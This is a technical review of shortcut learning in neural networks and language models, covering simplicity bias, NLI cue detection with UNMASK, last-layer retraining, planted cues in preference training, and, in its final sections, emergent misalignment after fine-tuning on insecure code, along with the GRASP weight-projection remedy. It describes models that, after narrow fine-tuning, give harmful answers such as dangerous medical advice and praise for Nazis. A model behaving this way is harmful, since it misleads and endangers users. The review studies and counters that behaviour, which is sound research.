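In the coloured digits, colour predicted the label more accurately than shape did, and was probably also easier to learn. Testing whether ease of learning matters by itself requires a separate experiment. The tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest useful feature is called simplicity bias.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with a car, and the other paired the digit 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

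Four kinds of network trained on the combined images all reached 100% accuracy using only the digits. The researchers established this by replacing one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. The networks' predictions did not change when the photographs were replaced, and their confidence was essentially unchanged, but replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

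The digits were slightly more reliable than the photographs, so this experiment does not quite hold accuracy equal. In artificial data where both features were perfect predictors, the networks still used only the simpler one. Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the classes. A single cut-off on the simple feature separated the classes, while the classes alternated several times along each complex feature. One network used a single simple feature and none of the 249 complex ones.

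The preference persisted even when it reduced accuracy. In another dataset, the simple feature was right 95% of the time and each complex feature was always right. Networks trained with all the features scored about 95% and used only the simple one. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex features and scored 100%.

A likely reason is that the simple feature reduces the loss first and leaves little error for harder features to correct. As in SFT, the push on the correct answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the current probability of that answer. With two classes, 1 − p is about 0.5 at the start of training. Once the simple feature has raised p to 0.98, 1 − p is 0.02, so the push is one twenty-fifth as strong. The network may then learn the harder features very slowly or not at all.

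Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier work showed this bias on partly artificial data, because researchers lacked a general definition of a feature. These experiments also didn't use large pretrained models. A pretrained model may already recognise cars and trucks well, so a feature that is harder for a new network to learn need not be harder for a pretrained one.

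### Tests on vision-language models

A model can come to depend on colour during pretraining. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, on 37 kinds of fruit and similar foods without fine-tuning it on them. Its accuracy was 81.02% on ordinary pictures and 51.25% on pictures found by searching for phrases such as "purple lemon". The two sets contained different pictures, so style or background may account for some of the 30-point fall. Recolouring the ordinary pictures would isolate the effect of colour.

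Several studies have fine-tuned vision-language models and then tested them on a different kind of image. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), the closest parallel to the card result, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to read measuring instruments in computer-generated pictures. Before training, the model correctly read 10.9% of the instruments in generated pictures and 14.6% of those in real photographs. SFT greatly improved its performance on the generated pictures but made it worse on the photographs. RL with the same generated pictures improved its performance on both.

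RL had a much smaller advantage in sorting scanned documents by type. *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models* (2025) used the same Llama model as Chu and colleagues, with 1,600 training images. SFT was more accurate on documents like those in training, and RL was only slightly more accurate on documents from a different collection. Both methods left the model's image-processing part unchanged. This may have protected the SFT model's vision, although Chu and colleagues also tried freezing that part and still got poor results on the training cards.

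Gains from SFT on generated pictures can carry over to photographs. *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2-VL to say where in a picture an object was, using generated images balanced so that the model could not do well by favouring certain positions. Its accuracy rose from 61% to 99% on generated pictures and from 39% to 60% on everyday photographs. The 39-point gap after fine-tuning shows that balanced data did not remove the effect of the change in appearance.

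Other training pictures have been less useful. *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on simple visual puzzles. The model gained over 60 points on them but improved little on similar tasks that used real images. It did not get much worse on those tasks either, so a model can fail to generalise without forgetting.

### Training on misleading pictures

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning can teach a model to resist shortcuts in general. They began with questions about photographs that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and looked for errors caused by a misleading feature. For example, a model may see an umbrella and say it is raining when the picture shows sunshine.

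For each suspected feature, the researchers generated ten pictures with it and ten without it, without changing the correct answer. They kept the cases where at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate with the feature present. This left 124 misleading features, each with one original photograph and ten generated pictures.

All 15 models tested scored 37.9% or lower on the original photographs, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources they scored 64–85%. The scores on the original photographs are low partly because every original question was one that GPT-4o had got wrong. Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to look out for misleading features raised its score from 37.9% to 51.6%, while asking it to reason step by step made no difference.

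Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The researchers trained the same Qwen model on some of the misleading features and tested it on others. Training on the original photographs raised its accuracy on the unseen features from 35.2% to 45.6%, and training on the generated pictures raised it to 78.4%. The test used only about 25 photographs, but a rise of 43 points is too large to dismiss as noise.

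Accuracy on ordinary pictures, however, fell by 14%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had relied on shortcuts for some of its normal performance. Another possibility is that the model learned a new shortcut, rejecting obvious answers, because the most obvious answer was wrong in every misleading training picture. Consistent with this explanation, the model did better on unseen misleading features and worse on ordinary pictures as the researchers increased the share of misleading pictures in the training data.

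## Text classifiers that judge by surface cues

Recolouring a picture shows whether an image model depends on colour. Similarly, rewriting a sentence to remove a word without changing the right answer shows whether a text model depends on that word. Researchers have used this test mostly on classifiers, models that choose one label from a short list. Some of the best-documented shortcuts in text come from a classification task called natural language inference (NLI).

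In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Many classifiers learn the task from MNLI, a large crowdsourced collection of sentence pairs. Two surface cues predict MNLI's labels fairly well. The first sentence often implies the second when they share many words, and often contradicts it when the second contains a negation such as "not" or "never".

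### The HANS test

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether classifiers had learned to compare the meanings of two sentences or only their words. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it contains the same words. A model that only checks whether the first sentence contains all the words of the second will answer "implies" both times.

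This shortcut works well on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues found 2,419 training pairs in which the first sentence contains all the words of the second, and the first implies the second in 2,158 (89%) of them. A model may not learn much about meaning even from the 261 exceptions. In 133 of them, the first sentence has a negation that the second lacks, so a model could get these right with another shortcut.

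The researchers then built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. Word matching gives the wrong answer on half of them. Four classifiers trained on MNLI, including BERT, did well on MNLI test pairs, but their accuracy on that half of HANS was mostly below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT got none of the pairs right when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

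Pretrained BERT does well on grammar tests that require telling subjects from objects, so it probably had the information it needed. Adding pairs like those in HANS to the training data made the failures less severe. Both results suggest that the training data were a large part of the problem.

### Measuring a cue with an odds ratio

McCoy and colleagues already suspected particular cues when they designed HANS. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a method that looks for cues automatically and then checks whether a classifier uses them. The method measures the link between a cue and a label with an odds ratio. Here is an invented example with 1,000 sentence pairs.

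| Second sentence | Contradiction | Another label |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "never" | 60 | 40 |
| Does not contain "never" | 300 | 600 |

The odds of a contradiction are 60/40 = 1.5 with the word and 300/600 = 0.5 without it, so the odds ratio is 1.5/0.5 = 3. A ratio of 1 would mean the word and the label were unrelated.

The odds ratio describes the data and does not show how a classifier reaches its answers. A classifier that understood every sentence and got all 1,000 pairs right would produce the same table, so the odds ratio between "never" and its answers would also be 3.

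The 40 pairs in the top right cell are more informative because the word points to the wrong label in them. If a classifier wrongly calls 12 of these 40 pairs contradictions (30%) but makes the same mistake on only 30 of the 600 pairs below them (5%), it may be relying on the word. The 40 pairs could also be harder for some other reason, and only changing the word can rule that out.

In their introduction, Ravuru and Srivastava give "never" an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction in the real MNLI data. Their detailed results give the same figure for a list of 21 negation words that includes "never", so the figure probably describes the whole list.

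### How UNMASK finds and tests cues

First, GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs without their labels, in batches of 40, and proposes up to five patterns per batch. Each pattern comes with a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair. One line, for example, checks whether the two sentences share more than two words. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description. On MNLI this produced 625 candidate patterns, of which 172 remained after the program removed faulty and duplicate ones.

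The program then runs every candidate on the 5,000 pairs. It looks for links with the labels in 70% of the pairs and tries to confirm them in the other 30%. A cue passes only if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and the link is statistically significant in both parts, after correction for the large number of tests. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten cues with the best combined score for odds ratio, frequency and accuracy in predicting the label.

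The researchers next checked BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, on pairs where the cue points to the wrong label. All ten cues passed this check for both classifiers.

The last step uses counterfactual edits. GPT-4o rewrites a pair to remove the cue with as little change as possible, and the Python code confirms that the cue has gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the new pair without knowing the original label. If its label differs from the original, GPT-4o has to try again. For each accepted edit, the researchers calculate

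Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair)

where "label" is the one that the cue predicts and p is the probability the classifier gives it. If the right answer has not changed and the classifier does not depend on the cue, Δp should average about 0. Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as used if the average falls by more than 3 percentage points and the fall is statistically significant. The language models cost them about $10 for a full run.

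### Nine cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa

The edits confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same result in all three training runs. The table shows six of the ten cues, and the average shifts appear to be for BERT.

| Cue | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Average Δp (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Used | Used |
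| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Used | Used |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Used | Used |
| A negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Used | Used |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Used | Not confirmed |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

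BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same data, so each cue has the same odds ratio for both classifiers. Yet removing the fifth cue lowered BERT's probability and hardly changed RoBERTa's. Both classifiers used the negation list, which has a much lower odds ratio than the fifth cue. The odds ratio is therefore a poor guide to which cues a classifier depends on.

Ravuru and Srivastava treat the last row as their clearest case of a strong correlation that neither classifier uses, but the evidence is weak because they had only 27 edited pairs for this cue. The average shift of −7.4 points was about as large as the shifts for some confirmed cues and might also have been significant with more pairs.

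In film reviews, words such as "excellent" had odds ratios averaging about 5, but removing them changed BERT's predictions by less than one point on average. The edits did not confirm that BERT relied on any of the 13 cues tested. BERT could presumably judge a review from the remaining text.

The shifts for the confirmed cues may overstate how much the classifiers rely on them. A human reviewer checked 50 of the edited NLI pairs and found that in five, the edit had changed or blurred the right answer, for example by softening "never" to "rarely". A good classifier should respond to such changes in meaning. If its probability fell by as much as 100 points on a tenth of the pairs, the average would fall by 10 points even if it used no shortcut. This problem affects the comparison between BERT and RoBERTa less, since both received the same edited pairs. Edits also often removed several cues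 at once, so the whole shift cannot be attributed to one of them.

Some edits may have the opposite problem. In one printed example about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The list of negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot", so the program counted the negation as removed even though the sentence was still negative. If a classifier relied on negation in general, its prediction might hardly change after such an edit.

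### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a cheap way to repair a classifier once the cues are known. Most of the network turns an input x into a list of features z. The last layer then gives each class c a score

score(c) = w_c · z + b_c

and the class with the highest score wins. The weights w_c therefore set how much each feature counts towards each class, as *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains. Kirichenko and colleagues found that ordinary training usually produces useful features along with the misleading ones. If so, it should be enough to change the weights.

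Their method, deep feature reweighting, first trains the whole network normally. It then freezes everything except the last layer and refits that layer on a smaller dataset with equal-sized groups. A group is a combination of cue and label, so the invented table has four, with 60, 40, 300 and 600 pairs. Taking 40 pairs from each gives an odds ratio of (40/40)/(40/40) = 1. "Never" no longer predicts the label by itself, so giving it extra weight no longer reduces the loss.

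Normally, someone has to label the groups by hand. Ravuru and Srivastava used the Python code for each cue to sort the training examples automatically. They tested this on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled by whether they are toxic and which of eight identities they mention, such as Christian, Black or female. Pairing each identity with toxic or non-toxic gives 16 groups, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of them.

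| Classifier | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 92.6% | 59.0% |
| BERT, last layer retrained | 91.0% | 71.8% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary training | – | 55.7% |
| RoBERTa, last layer retrained | – | 72.1% |

Average accuracy hides the problem almost completely, because a classifier can be right 92.6% of the time and still get four in ten comments wrong in one group. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT using automatic groups, its accuracy rose by 13 points on its worst group and fell by less than 2 points on average. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% on the worst group with hand-labelled groups. The automatic groups worked about as well, but their small lead means little, since BERT scored 70.7% when Ravuru and Srivastava used all ten cues instead of the nine that had passed a stricter edit test.

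The ten cues included words for religions, races and sexual orientations, which together covered six of the eight identities. Another cue was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing insults, often together with other cues, lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 67 points, although nearly all the edited comments that a reviewer checked kept their original label. BERT evidently depended too much on particular words. But an insult is real evidence of toxicity, just as "excellent" is real evidence of a good review, so when edits show that a classifier depends on a word, people still have to decide whether it should.

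Simpler ways of finding cues did less well with this repair. The ten single words with the strongest statistical links to the labels were all insults, and retraining with groups based on them gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%. With a different repair, product of experts, the single words did better, at 69.3% against 66.0% for UNMASK's cues. The advantage of the more elaborate search therefore depends on which repair is used.

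### Why the same repair failed on sentence pairs

On NLI, retraining the last layer made BERT worse. Accuracy on its worst group, neutral pairs with a negation, fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the cues in NLI are spread across all three labels in a way that retraining the last layer alone cannot correct.

The last layer may also lack the features the task needs. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard important features towards the last layer. They retrained a classifier on features selected from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. If fine-tuned BERT has discarded the information about who paid whom before the last layer, retraining only that layer cannot recover it.

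The best result on HANS came from a version of product of experts, which changes the training of the whole network. A small extra model receives only the cues, and during training its predictions are multiplied by those of the main model:

p(y | x) ∝ p_main(y | x) × p_cue(y | x)

When the cues already make the right answer probable, the loss is low and the main model learns little from that example. Simplicity bias works in much the same way, but here a separate model learns the easy features, and developers discard that model after training. The best version also gave more weight to rare combinations of cue and label, such as the 40 pairs in the invented table.

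The repair raised BERT's score on HANS from 52.41% to 64.99%. The overall score is hard to interpret because a classifier that always answers "implies" gets 50%. On the misleading pairs alone, averaged over the three types in HANS, BERT's accuracy rose from about 5% to 37%. The repair clearly reduced BERT's reliance on the shortcut, but BERT still did worse on these pairs than random guessing.

Choosing a better pretrained model helped more. With ordinary training, RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS, 22 points above BERT. But before any repair, its worst-group accuracy on the toxic comments was 3 points lower than BERT's. Stronger pretraining seems to help with word overlap but not with every cue.

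### Cues that nobody proposes

BERT and RoBERTa are small models from 2018 and 2019. Ravuru and Srivastava chose them to check a new method because earlier work had established which cues each model uses. The results provide little evidence about how often current language models use the same cues.

UNMASK also misses cues that cannot be expressed in a line of code, such as a topic or writing style, and cues that the language model does not propose. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, encountered a similar problem with audio. They trained classifiers on clips in which the target sound always occurred with another, such as applause with laughter. In four of five cases, the classifier did significantly worse when the second sound was absent. Language models then described the parts of the clips that had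 most influenced the classifier. They identified laughter or speech in three of the four cases, but described wind only as "continuous sound".

A person could recognise the wind by listening to those clips, but UNMASK requires an exact test for every cue, so a vague description would not be enough. This is one reason to also examine changes in a model's weights, which can be done without first naming a cue.

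### Planted cues in larger language models

Researchers can avoid having to discover a cue by planting one in the training data. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, did this with Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared SFT with two methods that learn from good and bad answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs, with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and minimises

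−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model at the start, β is a constant and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) is similar but needs only a good or bad label for each answer, not pairs of answers.

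If every preferred answer contains a date and no rejected answer does, a model can lower the DPO loss by adding dates. Shuieh and colleagues planted such cues in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. In other datasets they restricted the range of answers, for example by using only sums with results from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three model sizes, first with 10% of examples affected, then with 90%.

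| Task and pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: certain words in the answer | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths: results only from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions on a text: certain words in the answer | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Questions on a text: a date in the answer | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
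| Questions on a text: answer never near the start | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions on a text: the answer is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

Planted words and dates made almost no difference to accuracy, but the models may still have learned from them. A correct answer with an unnecessary date is still correct, so a model could learn to add dates without losing accuracy. Counting how often the models added dates to new answers would be a better test.

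Learning to reply "no answer" lowers a model's score, here by almost 36 points with SFT but fewer than 3 with DPO. Even the largest model fell from 47.2% to 7.0% after SFT. The drop reflects a change in what the model was trained to do more than a shortcut, because nine in ten of the training answers were "no answer".

SFT also used a learning rate nearly seven times that of DPO and made three passes over the data instead of one, so it could change the model much more. DPO's scores on questions about a text stayed between 28% and 31% whatever the pattern, as we would expect if training had barely changed the model. As in the maths study by Huan and colleagues, the learning rate could explain much of the difference between SFT and DPO. The published results also don't include models trained without a planted pattern, so we can't tell how much harm the 10% level had already done.

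### Restaurant reviews that mention the ambiance

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), the researchers fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They set up the training data so that every review that mentioned the ambiance was positive and every other review was negative. The 4,279 test reviews had the opposite pattern, so a model that relied on mentions of the ambiance would give wrong ratings.

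After SFT, 40.3% of the models' answers followed the cue. Some of these may have been ordinary mistakes, and Africa and Mani excluded models in which fine-tuning had failed to produce the intended fault. Most answers did not follow the cue, even though it had fitted the training data perfectly. The wording of the reviews also predicted the ratings, and the models probably kept using it. They did better than BERT did on HANS, but the tasks are too different to attribute this to model size.

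Africa and Mani then tried consistency training, which trains a model to give similar answers when the prompt or the sampling method changes. Most versions fine-tuned the model on its own answers. Reliance on the cue fell in 86 of 173 runs, about half, so the training had no consistent effect.

We would expect this if the second-stage reviews came from the unused half of the same filtered data, as seems likely. In each review, the comments on ambiance would then imply the same rating as the rest of the text. A model would give much the same answers whichever it relied on, so training on those answers would not favour one over the other.

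The 70-billion-parameter models were an exception. Their reliance on the cue fell in nine of ten runs and by 25.5 points on average. But all ten runs started from only two fine-tuned models, so the result may not hold for other models of that size.

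## Training data that carry an unintended trait

Researchers can test whether a cue such as "never" affects a classifier by comparing examples with and without it. They cannot make this comparison within the training data if every example shares the same unintended trait, for instance if all the answers could have come from a malicious person. Fine-tuning may then teach the model the trait along with the task, and the trait can appear in answers about subjects absent from the training data.

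### Insecure code and harmful answers

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among these answers. This spread of harmful behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated subjects is called emergent misalignment.

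The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The rate also depends on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but cites an earlier study that did not find it in Qwen3-32B.

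A model could fit all 6,000 examples by writing insecure code only when someone asks for code, without giving harmful answers on other subjects. A model that harms users whenever it can would also fit them. Every example is about code, so the data do not distinguish the two models. The same problem arises with a card rule that never changes.

### The same code with a different request

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment.

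The second comparison helps identify the cause because it changes the request and keeps the answers fixed. If learning to write insecure code were enough to cause misalignment, the educational examples would have caused it too. Betley and colleagues suggest that an assistant who hides a flaw from a user appears to have bad intentions, while one who supplies a flawed example for a class does not. The trait therefore depends on how the answer relates to the request, so a reviewer who read only the code would not find it.

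The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of intention. A request for insecure code also makes insecure code a less surprising answer, so the loss probably starts lower and training changes the weights less. Either the difference in intention or the smaller weight change could reduce the misalignment.

Later results with other models are mixed. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code and found that 4.75% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. When they relabelled the code as a security exercise that the user had asked for, the rate was 0 in all three training runs. But in Nadaf's tests of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.8–5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version.

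Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, after training on the educational examples, was almost never misaligned on the standard questions. When the questions resembled the training prompts, however, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. The request clearly affects what some models learn, but changing it may restrict the misalignment to certain prompts without removing it.

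### How a shared trait adds up

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues propose a way to find a shared trait from the change in a model's weights, without knowing what the trait is. They explain its spread through the different speakers, or personas, that a language model can imitate:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, p) · P(p | x)

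Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, p is a persona, and the sum runs over all personas. If every training answer fits a malicious persona, fine-tuning may raise the probability of that persona on other prompts.

Their method uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the weight change:

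W_new = W + ΔW, with ΔW = BA

LoRA's rank is the largest number of independent directions that its change to a matrix can have. A matrix with 5,120 rows and columns has 26.2 million entries. At rank 32, B is 5,120 × 32 and A is 32 × 5,120, so LoRA trains only 327,680 numbers, or 1.25% as many.

For one matrix, let gᵢ be the gradient from training example i. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues split it into two parts:

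gᵢ = Sᵢ + Tᵢ

Each example's gradient has two parts. Sᵢ teaches the trait, and Tᵢ covers everything else, including the task. The total weight change, ΔW, is assumed to be proportional to the sum of all the gradients. If the trait pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, its contributions add up. The task parts vary more, because hard-coding a password and leaving a database open to attack are different flaws that presumably need different weight changes. The first singular direction of ΔW, where the matrix has its largest effect, should then be the trait's direction.

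The argument needs three assumptions:

- The trait is coherent. Sᵢ = αᵢuvᵀ, where u and v are the same unit vectors for every example. The vector v responds to a signal in the input, u changes the output, and only the strength αᵢ varies. Its average is ᾱ.
- The task is complex. The average task gradient M has r directions of roughly equal strength. If its total size is ‖M‖, no single direction is stronger than about ‖M‖/√r. The remaining variation between examples is random, with a typical size of at most τ.
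- The trait is surprising. Its strength ᾱ is much greater than both ‖M‖ and τ/√N, where N is the number of examples. The base model has no reason to expect a malicious author behind every piece of code, so learning this should require large gradients.

Let u₁ and v₁ be the first singular vectors of ΔW. Under these assumptions, the paper proves that

|u₁·u| · |v₁·v| ≥ 1 − 2‖M‖/(ᾱ√r) − O(τ/(ᾱ√N))

The left side is 1 when both vectors match the trait exactly. The last term shrinks as the number of examples grows, but the middle term does not, so more data of the same kind can't compensate for a simple task or a weak trait.

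Ignoring noise, the proof compares the strength of the average weight change along two directions. Along the trait's own direction, the strength is at least ᾱ − ‖M‖/√r. Along the first singular direction, it is at most ᾱ(u₁·u)(v₁·v) + ‖M‖/√r. The first singular direction is by definition the strongest, so this upper bound must be at least as large as the lower bound for the trait's direction. Rearranging gives the bound, with the task term ‖M‖/√r counted twice.

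Suppose the task has a total size of 5 and there is no noise. The last column gives the first direction when the trait is perpendicular to every task direction.

| Trait strength | Task directions | Strength of each | Guaranteed match | First direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 1 | 0.8 | Trait |
| 2 | 25 | 1 | 0 | Trait |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 0 | Trait |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | None | Task |

The second and third rows show that the method can work even when the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. In the last row, the trait is weak and the task is simple, so the method would pick out the task instead of the trait.

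### Blocking the direction or removing the concept

The remedy, called GRASP, takes two rounds of fine-tuning. The first is ordinary LoRA training, which may teach the model the trait. The researchers compute u₁ and v₁ for each matrix, then discard the fine-tuned model and start again from the base model. In the second round, they replace each gradient g with

g − (u₁ᵀ g v₁) u₁v₁ᵀ

For example, if u₁ and v₁ are both (1, 0) and the gradient has rows (3, 1) and (2, 4), the new rows are (0, 1) and (2, 4). The method that Jin and colleagues tried in the card game would set every entry except the 4 to zero, because it removes everything that involves either vector.

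The usual optimiser, AdamW, rescales gradients before it updates the weights, so some of the blocked direction could return. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured the part of the weight change along the blocked direction as a fraction of the whole change in 196 matrices. The average was 0.718 after ordinary training and 0.015 with GRASP, so very little of the blocked direction returned.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted concept from the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. If c is a unit vector for the concept and a is an activation, the method replaces a with

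a − (a·c)c

throughout training. The model then has to learn the task without using the concept. Someone must first find the concept, for example by interpreting the directions in which activations vary most or the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts. (A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations into simpler parts.)

GRASP needs no such label and does not change the activations. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that leaving the activations unchanged is better because the base model may need the concept for legitimate parts of the task. For instance, a model that reviews code for security flaws needs some idea of what an attacker would do. However, CAFT does not delete the concept permanently. Drake and Eberstadt explain that researchers switch the ablation off before they test the model.

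In Nadaf's experiments, removing a set of trait directions from the model's activations during training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to 0. This case is hard for any such method because giving reckless advice is both the task and the trait.

### Three tests of GRASP

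The first test used insecure code and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of eight general questions. The filtered score leaves out incoherent answers. The task score is the percentage of new programs with a security flaw, so higher is better here.

| Method | Misaligned, filtered | Misaligned, unfiltered | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
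| CAFT, main directions of variation | 0.5% | – | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | – | 87.3% |
| GRASP's projection, labelled direction, 2 passes | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP did very well on this test. Measured from the base model's 39.9% rate of flawed code, it kept about 97% of the gain from ordinary training after three passes and 86% after two. Its advantage over CAFT on the task comes mainly from the third pass. GRASP gave no misaligned answers out of 800, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, so the difference from CAFT's best result of 0.5% may be small.

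For comparison, the fourth row shows the results of blocking a direction that the researchers found by comparing activations for answers labelled aligned and misaligned. Misalignment was 0.6% after one pass but rose to 3.3% after two. Blocking the direction from the weight change therefore worked better, even though finding that direction required no labels.

For the second test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 7,049 conversations in which the assistant gives subtly wrong medical advice. They wanted the model to keep giving such advice on medical questions without becoming harmful on other topics. The task score, from 0 to 5, measures how closely the model followed the training style.

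| Method | Misaligned, filtered | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 |
| Removal from activations during training | 1.3% | 2.85 |
| Removal from activations after training | 0.3% | 1.18 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 |

All three remedies used directions from the weight change. GRASP reduced misalignment about fivefold without lowering the task score. Removing the direction from activations after training reduced misalignment slightly more, but the model refused 65 of the 800 general questions. Removing it during training gave the best task score, so the choice depends on how much a developer values each result. With at most 800 answers per method, the difference between 1.3% and 0.5% could be due to chance.

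The third test used ordinary writing from Reddit. The training set had 3,407 documents about personal finance, of which 70% leaned to the political right and the rest were neutral. The researchers then had the model write about subjects such as immigration and gun control. GPT-4o classified each of 600 continuations, with right-leaning scored as 1, left-leaning as 0, and neutral or mixed as 0.5.

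| Model | Average political score | Quality of financial content (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Removal from activations during training | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Removal from activations after training | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.397 | 0.99 |

GRASP removed 55% of the rightward drift. Ordinary fine-tuning made the financial answers much worse than the base model's, and GRASP recovered only about a quarter of that loss. This gave it the best financial score of the fine-tuned models, which the paper counts as an improvement in the task. Both results would also appear if GRASP simply made the model change less during training. Lowering the learning rate until ordinary fine-tuning caused the same drift as GRASP, and then comparing the financial scores, would help test this explanation.

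### Is the first direction the trait?

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that the first direction doesn't encode the task, because blocking it didn't destroy performance on insecure code. This isn't very strong evidence. Each matrix has millions of entries and GRASP blocks only one combination of them, so the model could have learned the task another way in the second round of training.

The paper also cites a gap between the first and second singular values of the weight change. In the medical test, the first was on average 2.3 times the second and accounted for 60% of the variance. In the political test, the ratio was 2.8. This fits the theory, but anything that every example shares, such as the answer format, could produce a similar gap. Fine-tuning the same model on secure code would show whether the gap appears without the trait.

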